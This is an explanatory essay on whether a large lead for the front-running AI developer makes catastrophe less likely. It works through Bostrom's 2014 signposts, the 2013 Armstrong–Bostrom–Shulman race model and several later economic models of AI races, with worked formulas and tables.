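# Whether a large lead for the front-running AI developer is good for the long-term future

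## The question and where it comes from

A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, are trying to build AI systems that match or exceed people at almost all intellectual work. The company with the most capable system at any given time is the frontrunner, or leader, and the company in second place is the follower. The lead is the distance between them, which is easiest to think of in months. If the follower needs nine months to match what the leader has today, the lead is nine months.

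Many researchers believe that AI far more capable than people could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, if its makers cannot control it. If they are right, the size of the leading developer's lead matters, because a developer two years ahead of its closest rival has plenty of time to stop and test its system, and one only three weeks ahead has almost none. But a two-year lead also gives a developer a great deal of power, and competition for the lead may be what makes everyone hurry. Whether a large lead is good for the long-term future is an open question. In 2014 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, briefly and tentatively answered that it is.

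### Bostrom's signposts

Bostrom gave his talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* on 9 July 2014 at a conference on effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good. The talk is mostly about how easily such reasoning goes wrong. Bostrom calls a consideration crucial if it overturns a plan instead of adjusting it. In his example, a hiker fine-tunes how much water to carry and then notices that the compass needle has come loose. Bostrom thought that people who try to improve the far future repeatedly make discoveries like this, each reversing the one before.

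One of Bostrom's examples, whether to fund nanotechnology, bears directly on leads. The argument for funding it is that it could bring new medicines and clean energy, and the argument against is that it could also bring new weapons of mass destruction. But if somebody will develop it anyway, it seems better to fund responsible people. If those people are already ahead, however, extra money only brings the technology sooner and leaves less time to prepare, which counts against funding. Then again, nobody prepares seriously until a large project is under way, and a project that starts early runs for longer, so perhaps funding is right after all. Bostrom went through a few more considerations and saw no reason to think that there were no others.

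Bostrom borrowed his approach to this problem from chess. No player can calculate every line to the end of the game, so a chess program looks some moves ahead and then scores the position by rough features, such as how many pieces each side has and how safe the king is. Bostrom wanted similar features, which he called signposts, for the long-term future. They should approximate the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a future that falls drastically and permanently short of what it could have been.

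For a quantity to be a good signpost, we must be able to tell fairly easily whether a given action raises or lowers it. We also need strong reason to be sure of its sign, meaning whether more of it is good or bad. A quantity that meets one of these requirements often fails the other. Expected value has the right sign by definition, but it gives no guidance because nobody can tell whether a particular action increases it. The number of people in a lecture room is easy to count, but it is hard to say whether the world is better with more of them in it.

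Bostrom set aside leverage, which is how much difference anyone's effort could make to the quantity. Leverage is essential for choosing a cause. *Superintelligence 29*, a reading-group guide to the last chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, lists two separate tests for projects: they should be good across many scenarios and moral views, and they should respond well to effort. A signpost only has to pass something like the first test. Bostrom wanted to work out which direction was good before asking what anyone could change, so he asked whether we would want more of a thing if we could have it without giving anything up. This is a large simplification for an AI lead, since nobody gets one without giving something up.

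Bostrom gave his guess about the frontrunner in two sentences of the talk. He said he would want the team that builds the first successful AI to have a long lead over the second, "many years ideally", so that it could slow down at the end and put in more safety measures instead of running a tight race. His slides list twelve quantities under the heading "Some (very) tentative signposts", with a plain "Yes" beside "Lead of AI frontrunner?". Synthetic biology got a "No(?)" and economic growth only a question mark, so the frontrunner entry was confident by the list's standards. Still, he told the audience that he considered the signposts tentative, expected disagreement, and saw them as closer to areas for investigation.

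The book explains the reasoning behind the guess more fully. *Superintelligence 28*, another guide from the same reading group, summarises the argument that when several projects are close together and the first to finish will gain large benefits, each may sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. Bostrom and two colleagues had formally modelled a version of this argument in 2013. The guide also reports an objection from Miles Brundage, who doubted that safety and capability trade off so neatly. Customers may reward careful firms, and systems that work closely with people may need to be safe in order to be useful. To the extent that he is right, a close race harms safety less than Bostrom feared, and a lead does less to protect it.

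In a later slide deck, *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem* (2017), Bostrom listed three conditions, any one of which he thought would make a closely contested finish end in "doom": safety takes significant extra work after the AI is complete, a safe system at first performs much worse than an unsafe one, or some level of technology lets any small, competent group destroy the world whatever everyone else does. He also guessed that the gap would be perhaps a couple of years if developers keep their work to themselves, perhaps a few months if they are very open, and zero if they are completely open. Even the longest of these gaps is well short of the "many years" he had wished for.

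### From a lead to a safer outcome

Bostrom's one-sentence reason contains several steps. Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. The leader has time to spare.
2. The leader knows that it has.
3. The leader chooses to spend the time on safety.
4. The time produces safety.
5. The result outlasts the follower's arrival.

Each step can fail while the others hold.

A nine-month lead lasts nine months only if the follower keeps to its present pace, and the follower may speed up if the leader pauses. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on compute growth and the verification of AI restraint, models the lead the same way, as time to respond that lasts until the follower catches up. A follower catches up faster if it relies little on diffusion, the spread of know-how from the leader. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives rough figures for the time available in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment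 risk* (2025), which sorts plans by how much political will each needs. A leading company acting alone has 2 to 9 months to use, the United States government might secure 1 to 3 years, and strong international cooperation might allow ten. He assumed these figures rather than measuring them, but they suggest that Bostrom's "many years" is out of reach for a company by itself.

Developers find it hard to judge who is ahead, and by how much, because they can see the models their rivals have released but not the unreleased ones. A leader that wrongly believes it has no lead will keep racing even though it has months to spare. If it overestimates its lead, it may pause for too long and let a less careful developer overtake it.

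The leader must also want to stop. Slowing down would reduce the company's revenue and prestige, and the people deciding whether to do it are the ones who would bear those losses. Plans for this situation tend to assume this willingness. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, which works out what a company in Greenblatt's 2-to-9-month position should do, assumes a responsible leader whose management would accept major sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months. That assumption is reasonable in a plan, but it is not evidence of what real companies do. In Greenblatt's Plan D, the company mostly does not care, and a small internal team does what it can with limited computing power, whatever the size of the lead.

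Even if the leader pauses, its researchers need to know how to use the extra months. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, a page of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI researchers are so far from the necessary competence that if humanity races to superintelligence, everyone dies no matter who wins. The page is responding to the idea that having good people in front makes the outcome good. But if it is right about the researchers, its argument also counts against short pauses, because a few more months of careful work would not close so wide a gap in understanding. The argument is weaker against a lead of many years. The value of a lead therefore depends partly on how hard the safety problem is, and may be greatest if the problem is moderately hard, so that a team could solve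 it with more time but not in a rush.

When the follower catches up, it has its own system and its own standards. The leader's care will have made only its own system safer, unless the leader has by then shared its safety methods, built defences that hold against a careless rival, or won an agreement that binds the rival too. It cannot count on staying in front. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the assumption that AI leads last, noting that the best American model's benchmark margin over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. These figures are now old and don't measure the lead in months, but they show how quickly an apparent advantage can shrink.

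If each step in the chain had an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would hold about 33 percent of the time. That chance would still be worth having if a failed chain only wasted the lead.

A large lead can also do harm, as can the race to gain one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race in which every party puts enormous value on finishing first would leave less time to solve the control problem, draw resources away from safety research, and make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety. A rival that sees itself falling behind may also take risks it would otherwise refuse. The same work suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI to avoid lagging behind. A leader that gets far enough ahead may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead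 so large that its holder could dominate everyone else. Bostrom's 2017 slides list as an argument for openness that a smaller gap could reduce the risk of a small group monopolising the benefits. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a lead adds to the time available for a response, while stakes that favour the leader add to the time needed. If a wider lead also improved the leader's odds in an open race, the two effects would work against each other. The model does not connect them, so it does not settle which would be larger.

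### Which lead, and how it grows

Arguments about leads often go wrong because "being ahead" can mean several things. For example, people can easily confuse wanting a longer lead with wanting faster AI. In his slides, Bostrom answers "Yes" to the lead of the frontrunner but "No" to artificial intelligence, which he wanted to arrive somewhat later than it would by default. Faster progress can also shorten a lead. A follower that needs eight months to reach the leader's current position needs only four if its pace doubles.

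A lead between companies is also different from a lead between countries. Bostrom's question was about a company, project or team. Ten years later Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument about countries. "Every month of lead will matter for safety too", he wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, where the rival is the Chinese Communist Party. The two leads can differ widely in size. If an American company is three months ahead of another American company and twelve months ahead of the best Chinese one, the United States has a twelve-month lead, but the company in front can use only three of those months before its domestic rival overtakes it. To use the other nine, the American companies would have to slow down together, by agreement or because their government made them. Greenblatt's figures differ in the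 same way, with months for a company and years for a government.

The remaining distinction is between widening a lead by speeding up the leader and widening it by slowing down the follower, which can produce the same gap. Suppose the leader is on course to build a dangerously capable system in month 24 and the follower in month 30.

| | Leader arrives | Follower arrives | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
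| As things stand | month 24 | month 30 | 6 months |
| Leader six months faster | month 18 | month 30 | 12 months |
| Follower six months slower | month 24 | month 36 | 12 months |

Both changes double the lead. Suppose the leader is as careful as Bostrom hoped, and holds its finished system back for safety work until the follower is about to catch up. With a faster leader, that moment still comes in month 30, as it would have without either change. The world gets six more months of work on the finished system, but six fewer months of preparation before it exists. That could be an improvement if, as in one of Bostrom's 2017 conditions, important safety work has to wait until the system is complete. With a slower follower, the careful leader can wait until month 36.

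If the leader does not wait, speeding it up puts the dangerous system into use in month 18 instead of month 24, with less preparation and no benefit from the longer lead. Slowing the follower leaves the date at month 24. Speeding up the leader therefore relies on the leader's restraint in a way that slowing the follower does not.

Speeding up the leader is a worse bet if its know-how leaks. If the follower can copy enough of the leader's advances to arrive three months sooner, the lead is nine months instead of twelve, and both systems arrive earlier than they otherwise would have. Secrecy and better security at the leader's laboratories limit that leak and slow the follower without speeding anyone up. Harsher measures, such as cutting off the follower's supply of chips, may give it a new reason to race.

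## The 2013 race model, in which safety grows with the lead

Nine months before Bostrom's talk, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) put the argument about close races into mathematical form. In its model, when everyone knows who is ahead and by how much, the leader's safety rises in direct proportion to its lead, up to a limit.

### The rules of the race

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which stands for its talent, money and other resources. Each also picks a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The race ends once one team builds the AI, so only that team's precautions affect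 the outcome.

Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random, with every value from 0 to a maximum µ equally likely. The larger µ is, the more capability matters compared with cutting precautions. If µ is 10, the gap between two teams is usually larger than 1, the most a team can gain by dropping all its precautions. If µ is 0.1, even the weakest team can win by dropping enough precautions.

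A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the team's enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 the teams do not mind who wins, and at e = 1 they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team could gain by changing only its own. Real teams might reach one gradually, each reducing its safety precautions a little in response to the others.

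The model measures capability and safety on the same scale. Let Δ be the gap in capability between the leader and the follower. A lead of Δ = 0.2 offsets a fifth of the ground the leader would lose by taking full precautions. The model doesn't include time, but if full precautions would delay a team by ten months, a lead of 0.2 would be roughly two months.

### Why safety equals the lead divided by enmity

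Suppose every team knows every other team's capability. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, because a disaster leaves it with nothing. How safe it can be depends on how the follower responds.

The follower is behind by Δ, so to win it must set its safety slightly more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety is s, the follower wins with a safety of about s − Δ. This is also the follower's expected payoff, since it gets 1 with that probability and 0 otherwise.

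Alternatively, the follower can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability s, and its success is worth 1 − e to the follower, so the follower's expected payoff is s(1 − e).

The follower therefore stands back as long as

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

So the leader chooses a safety of Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is more than 1. If it took more precautions, the follower would skimp on safety to overtake it. Taking fewer would add risk without improving the leader's chance of winning.

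With a lead of 0.2 and enmity at its maximum of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80 percent. With the same lead and enmity of 0.25, the leader's safety is 0.8 and the risk is 20 percent. The follower then has no reason to undercut, because it expects a payoff of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 from standing back and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 from undercutting. If the leader raised its safety to 0.9, the follower would expect 0.675 from standing back but about 0.7 from undercutting. It would undercut and win, so the leader's extra caution would increase the risk of disaster to about 30 percent.

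The table gives the risk for a few other values.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 20% | 0% |

Halving enmity increases safety exactly as much as doubling the lead, so teams that trust each other more can be equally safe with a shorter lead. Armstrong and colleagues think people can reduce enmity, for example by sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

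The zero in the table's last row shows that a lead can also be longer than necessary. Once the lead is as large as the enmity, the leader can take full precautions, and any further lead adds no safety. If full precautions take ten months and enmity is 0.25, a lead of two and a half months is as safe as a lead of two years. The "many years" that Bostrom wished for are useful in this model only if full precautions also take years.

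Armstrong and colleagues hold enmity fixed, but in reality it may grow with the lead, since rivals have more to fear from losing if a winner that is far ahead could dominate everyone else. Suppose the lead doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, and the followers' alarm doubles enmity from 0.25 to 0.5. Safety stays at 0.8 because the two changes cancel out.

The number of teams matters only because it affects the lead. A team in third place would have to cut even more corners than the follower to win, so its presence changes nothing. But when more teams draw their capabilities from the same range, the best two tend to be closer together. With n teams, the average lead is µ/(n + 1). If µ and e are both 1, going from two teams to five reduces the average lead from 1/3 to 1/6 and raises the average risk from 2/3 to 5/6.

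### What happens when teams know less

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. They thought AI research in 2013 was close to the second case, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

Their formulas give these average risks for two teams:

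| | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand, because each team must then decide whether to cut corners as if it were an average team. When teams know more, some discover that cutting corners is to their advantage.

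Which teams take risks depends on what they know. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take risks, so the winner is reckless only if all the teams are weak. If capabilities are public, the winner takes risks whenever the follower is close, even if both are very capable. As µ grows, a close finish remains more common than a field of only weak teams. At µ = 4 and e = 1, the risk for two teams is about 8 percent with private knowledge and 23 percent with public knowledge. When µ and enmity are both low, private knowledge can be riskier, as in the table's last row.

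The middle row also shows that a variable lead is less safe than a steady one with the same average. The average lead there is 2/3, and if the lead were always 2/3, the risk would be 33 percent. With public knowledge, the risk is 42 percent, because the surplus from a very long lead cannot make up for the danger of a short one.

This complicates the second step in Bostrom's argument, that the leader knows it has time to spare. A leader that learns it is well ahead can take full precautions, but one that learns its rival is close takes fewer. A leader can learn either from published benchmark scores.

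### What the model takes for granted

Armstrong and colleagues examine only the first two of the five steps from a lead to a safer outcome, whether the leader has time to spare and whether it knows this. They assume the other three. The leader always spends its lead on safety, because in the model it has no revenue, investors or prestige to gain by finishing early. Precautions always work, because s is by definition the chance of avoiding disaster. The follower never builds a careless system of its own afterwards, because the race ends when the leader finishes.

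Leads in the model also arise by chance. No team can work to widen its lead, so the model can't be used to study the downsides of competing for one. It still suits Bostrom's question, because he set those downsides aside. But they are a large part of the problem for someone deciding whether to help a particular laboratory get further ahead.

The model also leaves out overtaking. When capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins. The follower's threat to undercut the leader on safety limits how safe the leader can be, but the follower never carries it out. Each team also chooses its level of safety once, before the race starts, so the model can't represent a leader slowing down at the end, as Bostrom wanted. A real company might race for years and become much more careful once its managers believe that their next system could be dangerous.

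In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out that questions about watching rivals or coordinating with them over time don't arise in a static race like this one. Other economists have modelled firms that can react to one another during the race, and Han and colleagues have studied firms that copy whichever behaviour succeeds. But several later papers kept the single choice and changed other parts of the model.

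### Adding luck

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, think this is too strong, because research depends partly on luck. Their model has two states racing to build a dangerous military technology. A state's performance k is still its capability minus its safety, but a higher k only improves its chance of winning, which is

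exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)).

The number m is the decisiveness of the race. A state ahead by 0.2 in performance wins about 55 percent of the time if m is 1, 77 percent if m is 6 and 98 percent if m is 20. As m grows without limit, luck stops mattering and the leader's safety returns to Δ/e.

If m, the decisiveness of the race, is very low, a state gains almost nothing by cutting corners, so both states take full precautions and the size of the lead hardly matters. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early on, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high in the final stages. If they are right, a lead is most valuable near the end of the race, when Bostrom wanted the leader to use it. But they admit that decisiveness is difficult to measure, so it is hard to tell how decisive the AI race is.

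Luck also changes the result about information. When states learn their rival's capability, they compete less if the gap is wide and cut corners if it is narrow. In a simulation with e = 0.9 and µ = 1.44, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge until m reaches about 6, and more dangerous after that. The "curse of too much information" that Armstrong and colleagues described therefore applies mainly to races in which a small advantage is nearly certain to win. Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as private knowledge.

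One of the paper's historical examples is the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about how many intercontinental missiles his factories were producing, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. The United States, thinking it was behind, built quickly. In 1961 it learned that it had about 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues take this as a case where hidden capabilities made a state that thought it was behind take more risk. The case shows that a country can badly misjudge who is ahead, but it is weaker evidence about safety, because the United States responded by building more missiles, and the model is about the chance that a new technology causes an accident.

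Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's precautions count, since in a real race the loser may run dangerous tests of its own. They let overall safety depend partly on the loser, and find that the more it does, the more dangerous the race becomes. The loser is usually the less capable state, which tends to be less careful. Each state also benefits less from its own precautions, so both take fewer. Even if a careful leader wins, everyone may therefore still be exposed to the follower's mistakes.

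A wider gap can even increase the risk when rivals are very hostile. Emery-Xu and colleagues report this result from an earlier model by Stafford and colleagues, in which a wider gap reduced the risk when enmity was low. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, suggests why. A laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable won't use a risky technology unless it catches up. A capable and very hostile laggard may risk using it while still behind, and catching up then reduces the shared danger. This is an exception to Bostrom's guess, and it arises in the kind of rivalry where people most want a large lead.

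### Sharing the winnings

The formula Δ/e suggests that a short lead would allow more safety if losing were less bad. In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which AI firms promise to donate a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added this promise to the 2013 model.

The promise narrows the gap between winning and losing. The winner keeps less, and the losers get some satisfaction from seeing the money go to causes they care about. How much satisfaction depends on a number d, which is 0 if firms value the donations as highly as their own profits and 1 if they think them as bad as a disaster. If firms pledge a share τ of the prize, everyone behaves as if enmity had fallen from e to

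e(1 − τ) / (1 − τd).

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 without a pledge. If the firms pledge half the prize and d is 0.2, effective enmity falls to about 0.28 and the leader's safety rises to 0.72. Without a pledge, reaching that level would take a lead of 0.36. The leader's expected payoff also rises, from 0.4 to about 0.65, because it is far more likely to survive to collect the prize, even though the prize is now worth only 90 percent as much to it.

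But a leader whose lead is at least as large as its enmity takes full precautions without any pledge, so signing only costs it money. Bova and colleagues argue that firms which sign early will rarely want to withdraw once they learn where they stand. This is convincing for leaders with a narrow lead, but less so for the others. In the paper's main example, with two firms, µ = 2 and e = 0.5, the lead is at least 0.5 about 56 percent of the time. In all those cases the leader would prefer not to have signed unless it values the donations as much as its profits. Its withdrawal would not reduce safety in the model, but good causes would lose the donations.

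The firms must also trust the winner to pay. A company that has just built a transformative AI may be powerful enough to obstruct any court that tries to enforce the pledge. Rivals who foresee this might not trust the pledge, and they would then keep cutting corners.

### More firms and more resources

Armstrong and colleagues treat capability as fixed and assume that safety slows a team down. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) instead have firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts the industry towards speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

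There is also a critical number of firms, below which a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above it, AGI has negative expected value, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explained in an article from her university's policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so while others are racing it may as well try to win.

Whether extra resources make AGI safer also depends on this critical value. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer when there are few firms, because developers have room to work on safety alongside capability, but more dangerous when there are too many. If only a few firms are in the race, a limit on computing power could therefore delay AGI and still make it more likely to go wrong. The result concerns resources for each firm, so it does not show that governments should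 give more to the leader alone.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that if one firm can convincingly promise to go slower and spend more on safety, its rivals slow down too. In the 2013 model, by contrast, the follower undercut a leader that was too cautious. A leader with a short lead might therefore do better by changing what its rivals expect than by trying to get further ahead.

Extra rivals do not increase the danger in every model. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) finds that two competitors are the worst case, at least if the prize is small compared with the loss from a catastrophe. Every player in this model deploys its own version of the technology, and the riskiest version determines the risk for everyone. If all the players take equal risks, the benefit of taking slightly more risk is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of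 players. This is 1/4 for two players and 4/25 for five. When there are many players, one that takes a little more risk will probably still lose, so it has less reason to do so.

Polborn's players start level, so none has a lead to give up for safety. They also end up equally reckless, and how reckless depends only on the player who values winning most. If one of them held back, it would reduce its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. The effect of merging laboratories therefore depends on which model fits. Going from three competitors to two would lower the average risk in the 2013 model with public capabilities, because the top two would usually be further apart. In Polborn's model, a race is most dangerous with two competitors, so the same merger would increase the risk.

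## A 2026 model of a leader that can wait

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model a leader that can slow down during the race, which the 2013 model left out. Their two firms can speed up, slow down or stop at any moment, and each can see the other's progress. They find that a longer lead never makes a racing leader slow down, and in some cases makes a careful leader race.

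### Speed, safety and profit

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A firm that races for one unit of time gains one unit of capability. A firm that pauses keeps what it has built and can resume at any time.

A safety threshold marks how much capability the world can handle at a given time. It represents things like the state of safety research and the readiness of institutions, and it rises separately from the firms' capabilities, at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. If g is 0.5, the threshold rises half as fast as a racing firm's capability.

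The risk of disaster depends only on how far the more capable firm is above the threshold. There is no risk at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster strikes at some rate per unit of time, called the hazard, which never falls as the distance grows. If the firm pauses, the risk continues until safety catches up with its existing capability. For example, if g is 0.5, a firm 0.2 above the threshold has to pause for 0.4 units of time to become safe.

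A firm's profit is exp(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β measures how much it loses from its rival's. With α = 2 and β = 1, a firm that adds 0.1 to its capability raises its profit by about 22 percent, and a rival that adds 0.1 lowers it by about 10 percent. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms earn more if they advance together. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, and losing those profits is the firms' only reason to avoid one.

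### How a leader spends its lead

The strategy that Fudenberg and Koh call pacing works like this:

1. The follower races until it draws level with the leader, if it ever does.
2. The leader races to a distance above the threshold that it has chosen, and then pauses. The best distance may be zero, or the leader may do best never to pause at all.
3. If safety catches up before the follower does, the leader moves along the threshold at speed g while the follower keeps racing.
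4. Once the firms are level, they wait for safety if they are still above the threshold. After that, both move at speed g and run no risk.

A leader that pauses completely with a lead of 0.1 has 0.1 units of time before the follower catches up. If it moves at speed g instead, the gap closes more slowly and the lead lasts 0.1/(1 − g) units, which is 0.2 if g is 0.5 and 1 if g is 0.9. The same lead therefore lasts longer when safety is advancing quickly.

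In the careful strategy, the follower races because it adds no risk while it is behind, and the sooner it catches up, the sooner both firms can pace together. If the follower moved slowly, the leader would have less reason to wait for it.

### When firms race and when they pace

The hazard may rise as a race goes on, so Fudenberg and Koh summarize it as a single number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the actual hazard. The firms' behavior depends on how the effective hazard compares with two cutoffs.

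The lower cutoff for the hazard is (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that races instead of pacing goes faster by 1 − g. If both firms race, each gains from its own extra speed and loses from its rival's, so each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard is below this cutoff, racing together is worth more to the firms than pacing together.

The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α, which is how much racing adds to a firm's profit growth rate when its rival will race whatever happens. If the hazard is above this cutoff, slowing down is worthwhile even against such a rival.

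| Effective hazard | What the firms can do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | They can race forever, but they cannot stay level and pace forever, because either would gain by breaking away |
| Between the cutoffs | They can pace or race forever, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above (1 − g)α | They can pace, but they cannot both race forever from every position, because a leader on the threshold would gain by slowing down for a while |

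In the middle region, both firms would prefer to pace, but each will race if it expects the other to race. This region's width is (1 − g)β, so it grows with the harm each firm's progress does to the other.

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier, mainly because a firm gives up less growth by keeping to the safe speed. With α = 2, β = 1 and a constant hazard of 0.4, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 if g is 0.5, so the firms race. If g is 0.7, the cutoffs are 0.3 and 0.6, and either outcome is possible. If g is 0.9, they are 0.1 and 0.2, and racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. But if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability.

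In these results the firms respond only to their current positions. If they can also respond to past behaviour, a threat to race forever after any breach can keep two level firms pacing, provided that pacing is worth more to them than racing. But if they have enough to gain from growth, both firms can earn more than they would by pacing if they take turns to race while the other waits. This exposes everyone to more risk, so the cooperation that is best for the firms is not always the safest.

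### A leader that decides not to pause

Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with g = 1/2, α = 2 and β = 1. The leader starts at the threshold, with a capability of 0.20, and the follower starts at 0.10. The hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold. The effective hazard is 0.9, which puts the firms in the middle region.

The model has no fixed unit of time, but its discount rate can be used to estimate the scale. The firms discount future profits at a rate of 3 per unit, so if a real firm discounted at 30 percent a year, one unit would be ten years. The leader's 0.10 would then be a year's work at full speed.

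If the leader slows to the safe speed of 0.5, the follower draws level after 0.2 units of time, or two years on this scale, when both firms have a capability of 0.30. If the follower then also slows to the safe speed, neither firm runs any further risk. If it keeps racing, the leader has gained two safe years but lost its lead, and has to start racing anyway.

In that second case, slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader for each unit of its initial profit flow, and racing from the start is worth 0.3448. So a leader that expects the follower to keep racing does not slow down, even though the gain from racing is only about 1.5 percent. With these numbers, racing from the threshold carries about a one in three chance of disaster within five years and an 80 percent chance within ten. The leader accepts this risk for a small gain because it discounts the future heavily and counts only its own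 lost profits.

If the leader knows that the follower will pace after catching up, slowing down is worth about 0.370, 7 percent more than racing. Slowing down is worth as much as racing even if the leader gives the follower only a 17 percent chance of pacing.

### Why a longer lead can make matters worse

The paper's formulas also give the leader's payoff for other leads. In each row below, the leader starts on the threshold and everything except the lead is as before. Racing is worth 0.345 in every row.

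| Lead | Time until the follower is level | Slowing down, if the follower then paces | Slowing down, if it keeps racing | Chance of the follower pacing that makes slowing down worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.383 | 0.342 | 7% |
| 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.370 | 0.340 | 17% |
| 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.353 | 0.337 | 48% |
| 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.344 | 0.335 | none is high enough |

With a lead of more than about 0.29, or just under three years on the ten-year scale, the leader races forever even if it is certain that the follower would pace. The leader benefits from slowing down when its rival stops racing, which only happens once the follower has caught up. The further ahead the leader is, the longer it has to give up growth and lose profits to the follower before it gets anything in return.

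Fudenberg and Koh prove more generally that when a leader faces the pacing strategy, widening the gap can make the leader race when it would have paused, but never the reverse. As the lead grows without limit, the leader stops caring about the follower catching up and slows down only if the hazard is above the upper cutoff. Two firms that are level with each other can pace together at any hazard above the lower cutoff. So when the hazard is between the two cutoffs, level firms may keep each other safe where one firm far ahead would race.

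This is close to the opposite of the 2013 result, in which safety equals the lead divided by enmity. The results differ because the leader gives up different things by being cautious. In the 2013 model, it gives up only some of its chance of winning, which a long lead protects. Fudenberg and Koh's leader earns money the whole time, so slowing down reduces its growth however far ahead it is. Real AI companies sell their models while they develop the next ones, which is closer to the 2026 model. But if the first company to build a very powerful system ends the race by doing so, the 2013 model fits the last part of the race better.

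If the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff, a leader on the threshold slows down with any lead, large or small.

The further the leader is above the threshold, the longer it would have to pause and the greater the risk during the pause. In the example, a leader 0.2 above the threshold would have to pause for 0.4 units of time, with a 23 percent chance of disaster during the wait. At 0.4 above, the pause would take 0.8 units and the chance would be 64 percent. Beyond a certain distance the leader races forever, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and still leave it exposed to much of the danger. A leader closer to the threshold may also race a little further before it pauses. Bostrom wanted the leader to slow down at the end, but in this model a leader that is too far above the threshold by then has no reason to slow down.

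### Leads that nobody can see

So far, the model has assumed that each firm sees the other's progress immediately. In practice, companies often have AI models that outsiders have not seen. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, points out that OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further development before releasing GPT-4. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected them to release such models to the public.

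Fudenberg and Koh add this secrecy as a lag L between developing a capability and deploying it. A rival sees the capability only when the firm deploys it. Suppose both firms have agreed to pace and one secretly starts racing. It gains 1 − g on its rival per unit of time until the rival notices, so it builds a hidden lead of L(1 − g). With g = 0.5 and a lag of six months, the lead equals three months of work at full speed. The rival can then race too, but no faster than the cheat, so it never closes the gap.

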